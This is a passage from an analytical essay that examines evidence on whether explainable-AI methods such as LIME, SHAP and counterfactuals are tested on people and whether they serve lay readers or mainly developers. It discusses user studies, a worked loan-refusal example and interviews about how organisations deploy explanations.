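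Of the papers that Suh and colleagues did read, 54% had tested on people (128 of 237, though their paper also gives the figure as 56%). This is no better as an estimate for the field, because the search had selected papers that mentioned human evaluation of some kind. The other 109 mentioned it but had no test. Some compared their output with labels that people had supplied, which Suh and colleagues did not accept as a test, though it might have counted under the looser 2017 criterion. Others used human data only to train the model, or said that their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Papers that cited the 2017 workshop paper were about as likely as the rest to have a human test, with six of the eleven having one.

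Suh and colleagues also misreport the 2017 scan. They write that none of its 23 papers included empirical testing, but four of the on-topic papers and one of the off-topic ones scored 1 for validation. They describe the 23 as papers published at the workshop, but they were its recommended reading. Anyone who knows the scan only through this later paper will think the original evidence was much stronger than it was.

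The 0.7% and one-in-five figures can therefore both be calculated correctly. Nauta and colleagues went through papers that introduced new methods at a dozen selective conferences and counted the user studies. Suh and colleagues divided the tests they found through a narrow search by everything that a broad search returned, including papers that use explanations for scientific discovery and may not be meant for lay users. If 22% of the 18,254 papers contained user studies, there would be about 4,000 of them, and the narrow search would have missed 97%, which is high but not absurd given the missing words. The true rate across the wider literature could also be well below 22%, because flagship conferences aren't typical. For premise 4, one in five is much better evidence because Nauta and colleagues went through the papers themselves.

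### Whether every paper needs a human test

Some critics of XAI reject the assumption behind counts like these, that a paper without human subjects falls short. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists "Every XAI Paper Needs Human Studies" as the sixth of eight misconceptions in the field. It also criticizes explanation methods that serve no clear purpose and heat maps whose only merit is that they look right.

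They distinguish what counts as an explanation from whether it is good for a particular person. They agree that judging whether an explanation is good for someone takes a properly designed human study. Deciding what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question, they argue, and philosophy and mathematics are the right tools for it. This work has to come early because the number of possible explanations is unlimited, so experimenters need theory to narrow them to candidates worth testing.

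This is correct, but it leaves most of the charge unanswered. Miller and colleagues were objecting to how researchers decide what makes an explanation good, and Freiesleben and König accept that such decisions need people. They also think more careful thought about concepts would have been advisable in many of the human studies that researchers did run. Miller and colleagues could accept this criticism of hasty experiments.

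A more exact way to settle which papers need a human test comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose 2017 position paper was on the workshop's reading list. They distinguish three levels of evaluation, which Nauta and colleagues summarise:

- Application-grounded evaluation has domain experts use the explanations in a real application. Loan officers might decide real cases with and without them.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers might guess which of two invented applicants the model would accept.
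- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable stand-in, such as the number of conditions in a rule.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the functional level useful when, for instance, a method is too immature to show to users or an experiment would be unethical. They think it works best once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the kind of model being evaluated. They also propose that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation," a principle Freiesleben and König quote with approval.

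By this principle, many papers need no human subjects. Someone who finds a faster way to compute an existing kind of explanation can prove it by timing the computation, provided that the output is the same. Freiesleben and König give the example of using XAI to estimate a specific quantity, where speed and accuracy are what count.

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, is the most important case. People usually can't judge it by looking at an explanation. If a medical model relies on a hospital's logo in the corner of a scan, a faithful explanation will highlight the logo, and a doctor may well reject it as nonsense. An unfaithful explanation that highlights the lung will seem much more sensible. Nauta and colleagues cite several researchers who worry that user studies favour the wrong method because users prefer simple explanations that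 match what they already expect. One automated check avoids this problem by scrambling the model's internal values and testing whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model had learned, a flaw that a user study could not have revealed. Passing the check doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

Tests on people and tests of faithfulness can't replace each other. A perfectly faithful explanation might list 400 numbers, for example, and a loan officer might learn nothing from it.

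Other objections to testing explanations on people are more practical. Researchers often recruit participants through online platforms that critics describe as largely unregulated and badly paid, and the results are hard to replicate or compare. An early experiment can also end work on a promising idea before anyone has developed it. These are good reasons to run fewer bad experiments, but weaker reasons to run none. Machine-learning researchers still measure a model's accuracy on standard datasets, which, as Suh and colleagues point out, also took a lot of time to collect and are full of human biases.

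A paper claims more than it has tested if it says that its explanations help users to understand a model, trust it appropriately or make better decisions, but reports only an automated score. Suh and colleagues found that many of the papers that hadn't tested their explanations on people implied, and sometimes stated, that the explanations were obviously intuitive because they were short or in plain language. Short texts in plain language can still be baffling. Help from domain experts doesn't guarantee that an explanation is understandable either, because experts can be far too confident that they understand a method they helped to design.

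The important number is how many papers make claims about people without testing those claims on people, and none of these counts measures it. Nauta and colleagues recorded how each paper evaluated its method, but not whether the paper claimed a benefit for users. Suh and colleagues tried to isolate the papers with such claims by searching for phrases like "user feedback", but a paper can contain those phrases without claiming anything about people's understanding. The 22% therefore doesn't show that the other 78% of papers are at fault.

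Miller and colleagues had conceded this, since their validation criterion says only that it is necessary "(eventually)" to check whether an algorithm's explanations suit people. Suh and colleagues are stricter. They compare XAI to medicine and observe that no drug company would sell a drug without clinical trials, however good the results in mice. The comparison works well against a company that gives doctors an untested explanation, but less well against a research paper, because pharmacologists publish their mouse studies and nobody considers them failed clinical trials.

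In medicine, though, the trials eventually happen. If XAI researchers generally tested their methods on people a few years after inventing them, a low share of user studies in the first papers would be harmless. Nauta and colleagues counted 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing one, and the number of such papers rose substantially in 2019 and 2020, so some follow-up work exists. But neither they nor Suh and colleagues tracked individual methods to see whether anyone later tested them on people. The more serious complaint, that researchers keep putting the tests off, is therefore plausible but unproven.

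### Weak tests

Researchers can also test their explanations on people and learn very little. Suh and colleagues were unimpressed by many of the 128 tests they found. Thirteen of the papers didn't report how many people took part, and many gave no information about the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. That relationship matters because colleagues have an obvious motive to be kind. Many of the papers used college students, even for tools intended for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Others used real experts, but only two or three.

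The choice of participants matters more for this charge than for most complaints about small samples. If how well an explanation works depends on who receives it, testing it on people other than its intended users may reveal little about how well it works for them. If computer-science students follow an explanation easily, that may even support the charge, because their training is much like the researchers'. This objection does not apply to developers when they are the intended users.

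The questions were also often weak and easy for a new method to pass. Many of the papers only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them choose between the new method and a plainly worse alternative with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

More careful researchers ask participants to rate how satisfied they are with an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) examined whether such ratings distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Participants recruited online solved chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended the best move after a mistake. One group got no explanation. Another got what psychologists call a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no new content, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The last group got an explanation they could learn from, such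 as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved more puzzles without help.

The people who had received useful explanations did better on these final puzzles than those who had received empty ones, averaging 0.129 against 0.102 on a score that rewards speed and few moves. But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the explanations had explained. The people who received empty explanations also had the highest scores during practice, so a researcher who looked only at practice scores might have recommended empty explanations.

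Shymanski and colleagues make a bolder claim in the abstract, that most explanations will increase satisfaction whatever their quality. Their data don't support it. People given explanations were no more satisfied than people given none, as the researchers acknowledge when they discuss their hypotheses. Useful explanations did not produce significantly better scores than no explanation, either. The comparison of final scores covers only 70 people, because the researchers dropped attempts that were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. The satisfaction survey covers 96, but with only about 30 people in each group, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

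The same team's follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, deals with some of these problems. Its 189 participants tried to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming their American state pension. After practising with useful explanations, participants missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years after empty explanations and 2.9 after none. This time the team tested directly for equal satisfaction, and found that participants who had received useful explanations and those who had received empty ones were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

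However, not all the ratings were worthless. Participants who made smaller errors gave higher marks to the practice session and to the explanatory power of what they had read. The team takes this to mean that people were rating their own success rather than the explanations. That is likely, since they had seen their test results before they filled in the questionnaire. A survey taken before the test might have come out differently. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people's confidence depended on whether the heat maps they saw were meaningful, so users can sometimes tell meaningful explanations from meaningless ones.

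Both experiments used explanations that the researchers wrote by hand, so the results are evidence about questionnaires, not about any XAI method. They still raise a problem for the counts above, in all of which a satisfaction survey is treated as equal to a measured improvement in people's decisions.

Researchers who measure performance still have to choose the right kind of performance to measure. A common test is whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the model will do. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither this test nor subjective ratings are a good guide to whether explanations help people who work with an AI system. A loan officer might become good at predicting the model and still approve the same bad loans. Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring how well the person and the system perform as a team. But a chess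 pupil will have to play without the assistant, so the pupil's unaided score is the right measure.

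## Whether the usual explanation formats suit only specialists

Experiments on how people read XAI's standard outputs can test premise 5, that explanations which suit researchers tend not to suit other people. If non-specialists mostly can't understand what an explanation displays, the format is at fault and the premise is roughly right. If they mostly understand it but find that it answers a question they didn't ask, the fault lies with whoever chose that explanation for them without checking what they needed.

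### How the standard formats work

Many XAI methods produce feature attributions, which score each input feature, such as a word or an applicant's income, by its contribution to one output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes this approach as extremely popular. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. This is the work that Miller and colleagues singled out for praise. Suppose a model has decided that an online post is about atheism. LIME explains the decision in four steps:

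1. It treats the post as a list of words that can be present or absent, however the model represents text internally.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, and records the model's output for each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a much simpler model to those outputs, a weighted sum of perhaps six or ten words.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, π measures how close each copy is to the original post, L is the squared error between f and g, weighted by π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in practice is a fixed limit on the number of words g can use.

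LIME shows the reader a short bar chart of words, coloured by the answer each one supports. To use the chart properly, the reader has to know that it is local, meaning that the weights describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to this one. A word that counts heavily here may not matter in the next post. The reader also has to know that the method can miss the real reason. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no chart of image patches could explain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that readers should also not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's charts, which comes from its use of random samples.

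SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. To find the share due to an applicant's income, SHAP starts from the model's average output, takes the applicant's details into account one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes when income is included. That change can depend on which details were included earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

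SHAP splits the model's output for this applicant, f(x), into a baseline φ₀ and one contribution φ for each of the m features, so that f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that the baseline is the expected prediction when no detail of the applicant is available. SHAP guarantees that these parts add up to the output, which the original LIME does not. Lundberg and Lee also required that absent features get zero, and that a feature's contribution never shrink when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. They proved that only one way of dividing the output meets all three conditions.

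The proof is less decisive than it sounds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it leaves open how to calculate the output when some features are missing. One could draw a missing income at random from all applicants, or only from those who resemble this one in other respects, and the resulting contributions may well differ. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, and that the general-purpose shortcuts assume independent features and a linear model. All three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions also concern the arithmetic rather than what a reader will conclude from the numbers.

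A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. A common way to make one is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and colour the pixels by the size of the effect. The map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it responded to there. A bright patch over a dog's head could mean the model responded to the ears, the fur or a collar.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than giving every feature a number. For a refused applicant, an algorithm might look for such a change by trying random points farther and farther from the applicant's data until the model accepts one. The reader doesn't need to understand baselines or attributions, but does need to realise that the change is usually only one of many that would have worked.

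*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), published in the same year as the workshop paper, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. This counts against the charge, because those are the needs of people affected by the decisions, not of developers. However, Russell was the only one of the three in an engineering department, so the paper doesn't show that AI researchers were thinking about outsiders.

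### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0 or more. For one applicant, SHAP produces this:

| Item | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.4 |
| Income | −0.9 |
| Open accounts | −0.5 |
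| Short credit history | −0.3 |
| No missed payments | +0.6 |
| Total | −0.7 |

A total of −0.7 corresponds to a 33% chance of repayment, so the bank refuses.

A developer can use this table to check that the parts sum to the model's output and to ask whether income should weigh so much. They also know that contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentages. A contribution of 0.9 would raise a 50% chance to 71%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

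The applicant wants to know what to change but can't find out from the table. If the model is a simple weighted sum and each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.03 to the log-odds, the applicant, who is 0.7 short, would have needed about $23,300 more. But the table shows only how much the applicant's current income counted against them, and leaves out how quickly the score would rise with more income.

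The minus signs are no substitute. An applicant might reasonably read them as a list of things to increase. That would work for income, but if the model penalises people for having many accounts, opening another would make the score worse.

The baseline can mislead people too. In a model this simple, the −0.9 means the applicant earns $30,000 less than the comparison group's average. If the bank had chosen a group that earned $10,000 more on average but was otherwise the same, the baseline would be +0.7 and income would contribute −1.2. The model, the applicant and the total would be the same, but income would look a third more damaging.

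The result is much easier to use as a counterfactual: "If you had earned about $23,300 more, we would have approved the loan." In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) repeat the phrase about inmates and imagine a similar case, in which a refused applicant receives a SHAP list of 100 features when another $200 of income would have secured the loan. Their examples are invented, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

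Martens and colleagues also describe how counterfactuals can go wrong. A counterfactual may reveal a threshold the bank wants to keep secret, or the bank may give a counterfactual about income and leave out that the model would have accepted the same applicant if she were a man. If sex were one of the features, a full list of contributions would make its effect harder to hide.

The applicant may have a different question: "Why did you refuse me when you accepted my neighbour?" Suppose the neighbour has the same income and has also never missed a payment, but their open accounts contribute +0.1 and their credit history +0.3. The neighbour's total is +0.5. A good answer would be: "Your neighbour has fewer open accounts and a longer credit history." Either difference alone would have left the applicant at −0.1, so both belong in the answer. Income, the largest number in the table, doesn't come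 into it at all. (A real bank could hardly disclose the neighbour's finances, so it would have to use a typical successful applicant.)

A loan officer might get more from the original table than the applicant does. An officer who knew that the applicant was about to return from unpaid leave could see that the model had relied heavily on a temporary income, and discount its prediction. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish loan officers, who mainly want to judge correctly who will repay, from applicants, who may care more about how the model decides and whether it has made a mistake they can appeal.

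The applicant's main difficulty is therefore that the bank has answered a different question from theirs, not that the table contains numbers. Anyone who can read a bank statement could understand another column headed "Effect of an extra $1,000".

### What lay readers conclude

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no formal training in machine learning. The participants considered "Alex", whose request for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31 from a neural network. They saw three explanations of that score, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, a set of curves that show how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

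For each explanation, the participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. They could use only that explanation, and none of the three contained enough information to answer all four questions.

| Explanation | Questions it can answer | Unsupported answers, out of nine people |
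|---|---|---|
| SHAP | What mattered most; what helped or hurt | Effect of an increase: 4; what to change: 3 |
| Counterfactual | What to change | What mattered most: 7; what helped or hurt: 4; effect of an increase: 1 |
| ICE | Effect of an increase; what to change | What mattered most: 9; what helped or hurt: 6 |

The participants generally read correctly what an explanation displayed. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom noticed. Instead, they inferred one from a plausible but mistaken idea of how the explanation worked. With the SHAP chart, for example, one participant decided that features with negative contributions must have low values and that Alex should raise them. The same mistake would lead the loan applicant to open another account. All nine participants also assumed that Alex's ICE curves applied to other people.

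Showing participants all three explanations together didn't reliably help, even though the right answer to every question was then on the screen. They tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One participant had judged importance from the ICE curves and, when the SHAP chart seemed to agree, took that as proof that this was a sound way to read the curves.

Nine interviews can't establish how common these mistakes are, so Xuan and colleagues followed them with an online test of 316 people. Participants who saw a SHAP chart and a short note about it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it didn't, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and they chose it only 28.7% of the time. With ICE plots, the figure was 16.4%. Some participants may have suspected the answer was missing but guessed anyway, since people expect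 test questions to have answers.

At 67.6% correct, participants got about a third of the answers wrong even when the chart contained them, so the format is partly to blame. But they did worse when they tried to get information from a chart that it didn't contain. Most participants reported little familiarity with AI, so the test doesn't show whether specialists would have done better.

Lay people have done well with feature attributions in other experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues had lay people in mind from the start, and suggested that they might be more comfortable with a few weighted features, whereas machine-learning practitioners could handle small Bayesian networks. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. The recruits looked at explanations from two models that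 classified documents as Christian or atheist, and chose the model they thought would do better in the real world.

Accuracy on standard test data ranked the two models in the wrong order. The worse model scored 94.0% on that data and the better one 88.6%, but on a new set of religious websites they scored 57.3% and 69.0%. The worse model relied on accidental features of the original documents, such as the word "Posting" in the header, which appeared almost entirely in atheist documents. When shown LIME's explanations, most participants picked the better model.

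In another experiment, lay people improved the worse model by marking words it should ignore. Three rounds took them just under 11 minutes in total, and the retrained models did much better on the religious websites. Choosing between models and cleaning up their inputs are developers' jobs. Lay people did both with a format from a machine-learning laboratory, which is some evidence against premise 5.

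Chen and colleagues offer a likely reason why these results differ from those of Xuan and colleagues. They argue that an explanation can help people understand how a model decides, but that it can help them recognise the model's errors, or get the real question right, only if they have some relevant intuition of their own. Anybody can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but few people have a comparable sense of how a credit score should respond to the number of open accounts. In their experiments, participants were more likely to agree with a model when the researchers had removed the cues that would let participants use their intuition. On this view, the important qualification is familiarity with the subject, which a loan officer has and a machine-learning researcher may lack.

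### Whether specialists read them better

The most direct comparison of specialists with other people is by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people from Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made exactly the same moves and differed only in how they described them:

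- One gave a reason in ordinary language.
- Another only stated the action, as in "I will move right."
- The third displayed its Q-values, which are the program's estimates of how good each available move is.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, such as how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The Q-values had no labels, and nobody told the participants what they were.

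The groups differed as premise 5 predicts. The odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice as great for AI students as for people without an AI background, who leaned to a similar degree towards the robot that only stated its actions. Many of the AI students thought they could use the numbers to find faults, and one wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things."

However, hardly any of the students had worked out what the numbers meant. As a group they found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that stated its actions, but still ranked it as more intelligent. They assumed the figures must come from a sound algorithm. They couldn't have learned much about the cause of a fault from Q-values anyway, because these show which move the program rates highest but not why. Some people in the non-AI group also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they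 couldn't follow them.

The experiment supports a difference in taste but not the idea that numbers serve specialists well. The students preferred the robot that gave reasons to the numerical one on all five qualities. This was a harsher test of numerical explanations than most real ones would face, since a SHAP chart at least has labels. The students were only potential AI developers, and they ranked the robots without having to use the explanations.

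A good visual explanation can help specialists. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with the important parts of each image highlighted. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for its decisions rose from 12 to 25. There was no control group, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

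Ribeiro and colleagues used graduate students because they thought the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations. That suggests they saw limits to what lay readers could do, though they did not test whether lay people would have missed the snow. Training does not guarantee understanding either. MIT Technology Review reported that professional data scientists misread popular interpretability charts.

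### Explanations in plain language

If specialists and lay people both prefer ordinary language, an obvious remedy is to have a machine write explanations in it. Researchers tried this before large language models were common. In *Rationalization* (2017), 53 adults ranked three agents that performed the same task in the same way. They were more satisfied with the agent that gave reasons in English than with the one that stated its actions or the one that displayed numbers.

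MIT Technology Review described how Ehsan and his colleague Mark Riedl produced such reasons for a program that plays the video game Frogger. They recorded people talking aloud as they played, then adapted a neural network for translating between languages to translate moves in the game into remarks like the players'. The program could then accompany a move with "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck." A person might have said that after making the same move, but a reader can't tell from the sentence whether it describes what the program computed.

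Riedl defends commentary of this kind. He recalled watching the Go program AlphaGo play Lee Sedol while commentators discussed what it was seeing and thinking. "That wasn't how AlphaGo worked," he said, but he felt that the commentary was essential to understanding the match. This is fair for a spectator, but a refused applicant who wants to appeal needs the bank's actual reason. Martens and colleagues describe how an explanation could cite "employment stability" when the model never used it. A developer can at least check that the contributions in a SHAP table sum to the output, while a fluent paragraph offers no comparable check.

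Xuan and colleagues designed their chatbot to avoid inventing reasons. A large language model interpreted participants' typed questions and chose a suitable explanation method, and ordinary software then calculated the figures. In the interviews, this first version made relevant information easier to find but often left people's earlier mistakes in place. One participant read about the importance of each feature and still believed that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had provided better information but had not pointed out the mistake.

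Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second version that first checked whether the explanation on the screen could answer the question. If it couldn't, the chatbot said so and explained why, and then offered an explanation that could. In the online test, they compared this with a version that only pointed out the limits, and with no chatbot at all. Nobody could consult the chatbot during the test itself. These are the percentages of unanswerable questions that participants recognised:

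| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With either chatbot, participants also did better on the questions that the SHAP chart could answer, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since using a chatbot added about six minutes to the session. Practice can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, though, because they took similar amounts of time.

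Fluent language was only part of what helped. The chatbot also worked from the researchers' notes on what each explanation is for, how it works and what it can't show, including the misreadings they had observed in the interviews. A language model without such notes might answer just as fluently without correcting misunderstandings, as the first version often did. The online test didn't include that version, so the evidence against it comes from nine people.

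Readers are unlikely to notice the difference themselves. In the online test, people who had used the better chatbot were at least about twice as likely as people who had used none to recognise what the explanations couldn't be used to find out, but they did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. Shymanski and colleagues' chess players were likewise about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. A plain-language version written by a model hides the log-odds and the baseline, which would otherwise warn readers that the explanation might need care. Unless that version also states what the explanation can't be used to find out, readers are still likely to draw the wrong conclusion, and they have less reason to doubt it.

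### Format or purpose

Lay people in the experiments went wrong when they wanted an answer that the explanation didn't contain. This fits the results better than premise 5's mismatch between researchers and everyone else. Lay people used LIME successfully to spot words that shouldn't matter, and they mostly understood what the SHAP and ICE charts displayed. The same problem arose with counterfactuals, which eight of the nine interviewees misread even though the format's inventors had meant it for lay people.

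Explanations also seem to leave people's questions unanswered often. Xuan and colleagues report that 77.5% of the questions people typed to the two chatbots went beyond what the explanation on the screen could answer. That figure is rough, because a language model sorted the questions and participants had to ask at least five about each applicant, which probably encouraged them to range widely. With SHAP charts, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could change. A bank could probably have learned this before choosing a chart by asking a few applicants what they wanted to know.

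The main fault is therefore that researchers and the organisations that use their methods chose explanations without finding out what readers wanted to know. The formats make this worse, because a SHAP chart doesn't show its limits and unexplained numbers can impress people who can't interpret them. But that affects AI students as well as lay people, so it is a poor reason to think the formats suit specialists.

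A stronger test of premise 5 would give the same labelled charts and questions to XAI researchers, loan officers and applicants. Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without AI training but used unlabelled numbers, while Xuan and colleagues used labelled charts but left experts for future work. If only the researchers recognised the unanswerable questions, that would supply the missing evidence for the premise.

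## Whether developers were a proper audience and were well served

The usual reply to the charge is that developers need explanations too. This challenges premise 2, that the explanations are intended mostly for people who are not AI researchers. The reply succeeds only if XAI researchers meant to serve developers and the explanations work for developers.

### Who received explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) examined how organisations were using explanations a few years after the charge. The researchers interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations, in two groups.

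One group consisted of around twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use XAI tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led the interviews and asked what was hard about building and deploying models and whether explanations would help. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. They also wanted advice on which features to keep, and one suspected that five might work as well as sixty. Some hoped for a warning when the data reaching a live model drifted from its training data. Others needed reasons to give customers, or material for the internal reviews that financial regulators require.

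The other group, of roughly thirty people from about twenty organisations, described how they had put explanations to use. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The rest were professors who had advised companies. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the uses they heard about:

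| What the model does | Type of explanation | Who receives it | How the organisation judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Contributions add up to the output |
| Assesses insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Contributions add up to the output |
| Flags malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Contributions add up to the output |
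| Distributes cash | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity to small changes |
| Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Rates the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Distance between inputs |
| Handles access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers | Distance between inputs |
| Detects objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers | Distance between inputs |

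Engineers receive the explanation in five of the eight examples listed. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show how often this happens in general, but Bhatt and colleagues report the same pattern across their interviews. Engineers and data scientists were by far the most common users of explanations, mainly to check a model before releasing it.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explanations seldom reached "end users", but they use the term rather loosely. They classify loan officers and content moderators as domain experts, although both act on a system's output, as DARPA's intelligence analyst does. At least two of the eight uses therefore served the kind of person DARPA had in mind. None of the eight served the people affected by the decisions.

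The choice of interviewees may have exaggerated the pattern. Bhatt and colleagues mostly spoke to people who build, study or manage models, who would know most about their own use of explanations. One company in the study, for example, helps lenders explain credit-risk models. Risk analysts review the SHAP values before a model goes live, and the lender's customer-support staff can consult the same values when a borrower asks about a decision. Interviewing the support staff might have given a different picture of who uses explanations. Even so, the company said it did not yet show borrowers these explanations as the reasons for a decision, though it hoped to.

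The interviewees gave several reasons for holding explanations back:

- Organisations treated the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a good explanation, and the explanations often departed from it.
- An explanation could reflect a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data with no causal basis.
- Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited.
- Counterfactual methods often proposed changes that nobody could make.
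- Explanations could leak private information about the training data.

An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, so that drivers could see how it priced people like them. The calculation was too slow to use. A worse problem was that, when the insurer let it finish, it kept returning the same outliers, who influenced everyone's premium because they were so unlike other drivers.

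Bhatt and colleagues' finding supports both sides. It shows that developers were a real audience who used explanations in their work, so the charge can't be that nobody outside the laboratory used XAI. But the organisations said they wanted to explain predictions to the people who received them, and most had not managed it. Many of their explanations were used only by engineers because they were not good enough to give to anyone else.

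### Chosen audiences and leftover ones

In principle, developers have as good a claim to explanations as anybody. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that any claim about whether a system is interpretable must specify to whom. They distinguish six roles, all of which appear in a loan application: the people who create the system, the staff who operate it, the managers who make decisions with it, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose data trained it, and the regulator or ombudsman who may examine it. The creators want to understand the system so that they can improve it. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may not welcome this because an applicant who understands the model well enough could game it.

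Freiesleben and König make a similar point in discussing the second of the eight misconceptions they list, the belief that one technique could serve every purpose. Their example is counterfactual explanations. A rejected loan applicant who wants advice can't become younger, so the counterfactual should leave age out. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know that a younger person would have got the loan. The same refusal therefore calls for different explanations depending on the applicant's purpose, even for one person.

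Other researchers doubt that audiences divide so neatly. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that lists of roles confuse what people know with what they need, because an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer but know less about machine learning. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues interviewed a range of stakeholders in AI systems and found that stakeholder groups were not always distinct. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found that practitioners' needs changed with the stage of a project as well as with their role.

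All this justifies building explanations for developers, but it hardly rebuts Miller and colleagues, who began from the premise that a good explanation depends on who receives it. They can accept that developers are one audience among several and still object if researchers served developers while claiming to serve another audience.

There is some evidence that explainable AI researchers built explanations for themselves. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, divide the people interested in explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They observe that the first three groups write nearly all the literature and that users generally don't contribute to it. They did not want to take sides, and counted themselves as members of several of these groups.

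In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) searched for publications that state the benefits of explanations and sorted more than 100 of them by benefit. Of these, 78 mention trust, which Langer and colleagues associate with users and with the organisations that deploy systems. Only 29 mention finding and fixing bugs, a developer's concern, and all but six of those also mention trust.

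These counts are rough. The list includes publications that only discuss XAI, and where a publication didn't name an audience, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to assign one. Engineers also need to know whether to trust a model. But the difference is large, and it suggests that premise 2 is true of what XAI researchers said they were doing and much less true of who ended up with the explanations. Researchers who promise to help engineers find bugs have chosen their audience, and readers can judge the work by whether engineers find bugs. Work that was promised to help users trust a model appropriately has reached developers by default if only engineers ever look at the output.

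Langer and colleagues' list also shows how little evidence there was that explanations benefited developers. They say that most research had not checked whether explanations met anyone's needs, "except maybe" those of developers. Yet only 3 of the 29 publications that mention debugging had investigated it empirically, compared with 11 of the 78 that mention trust. The list has 13 publications for the claim that explanations help developers verify that a system does what it should, and none of them had investigated it empirically.

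### A watermark on the horses

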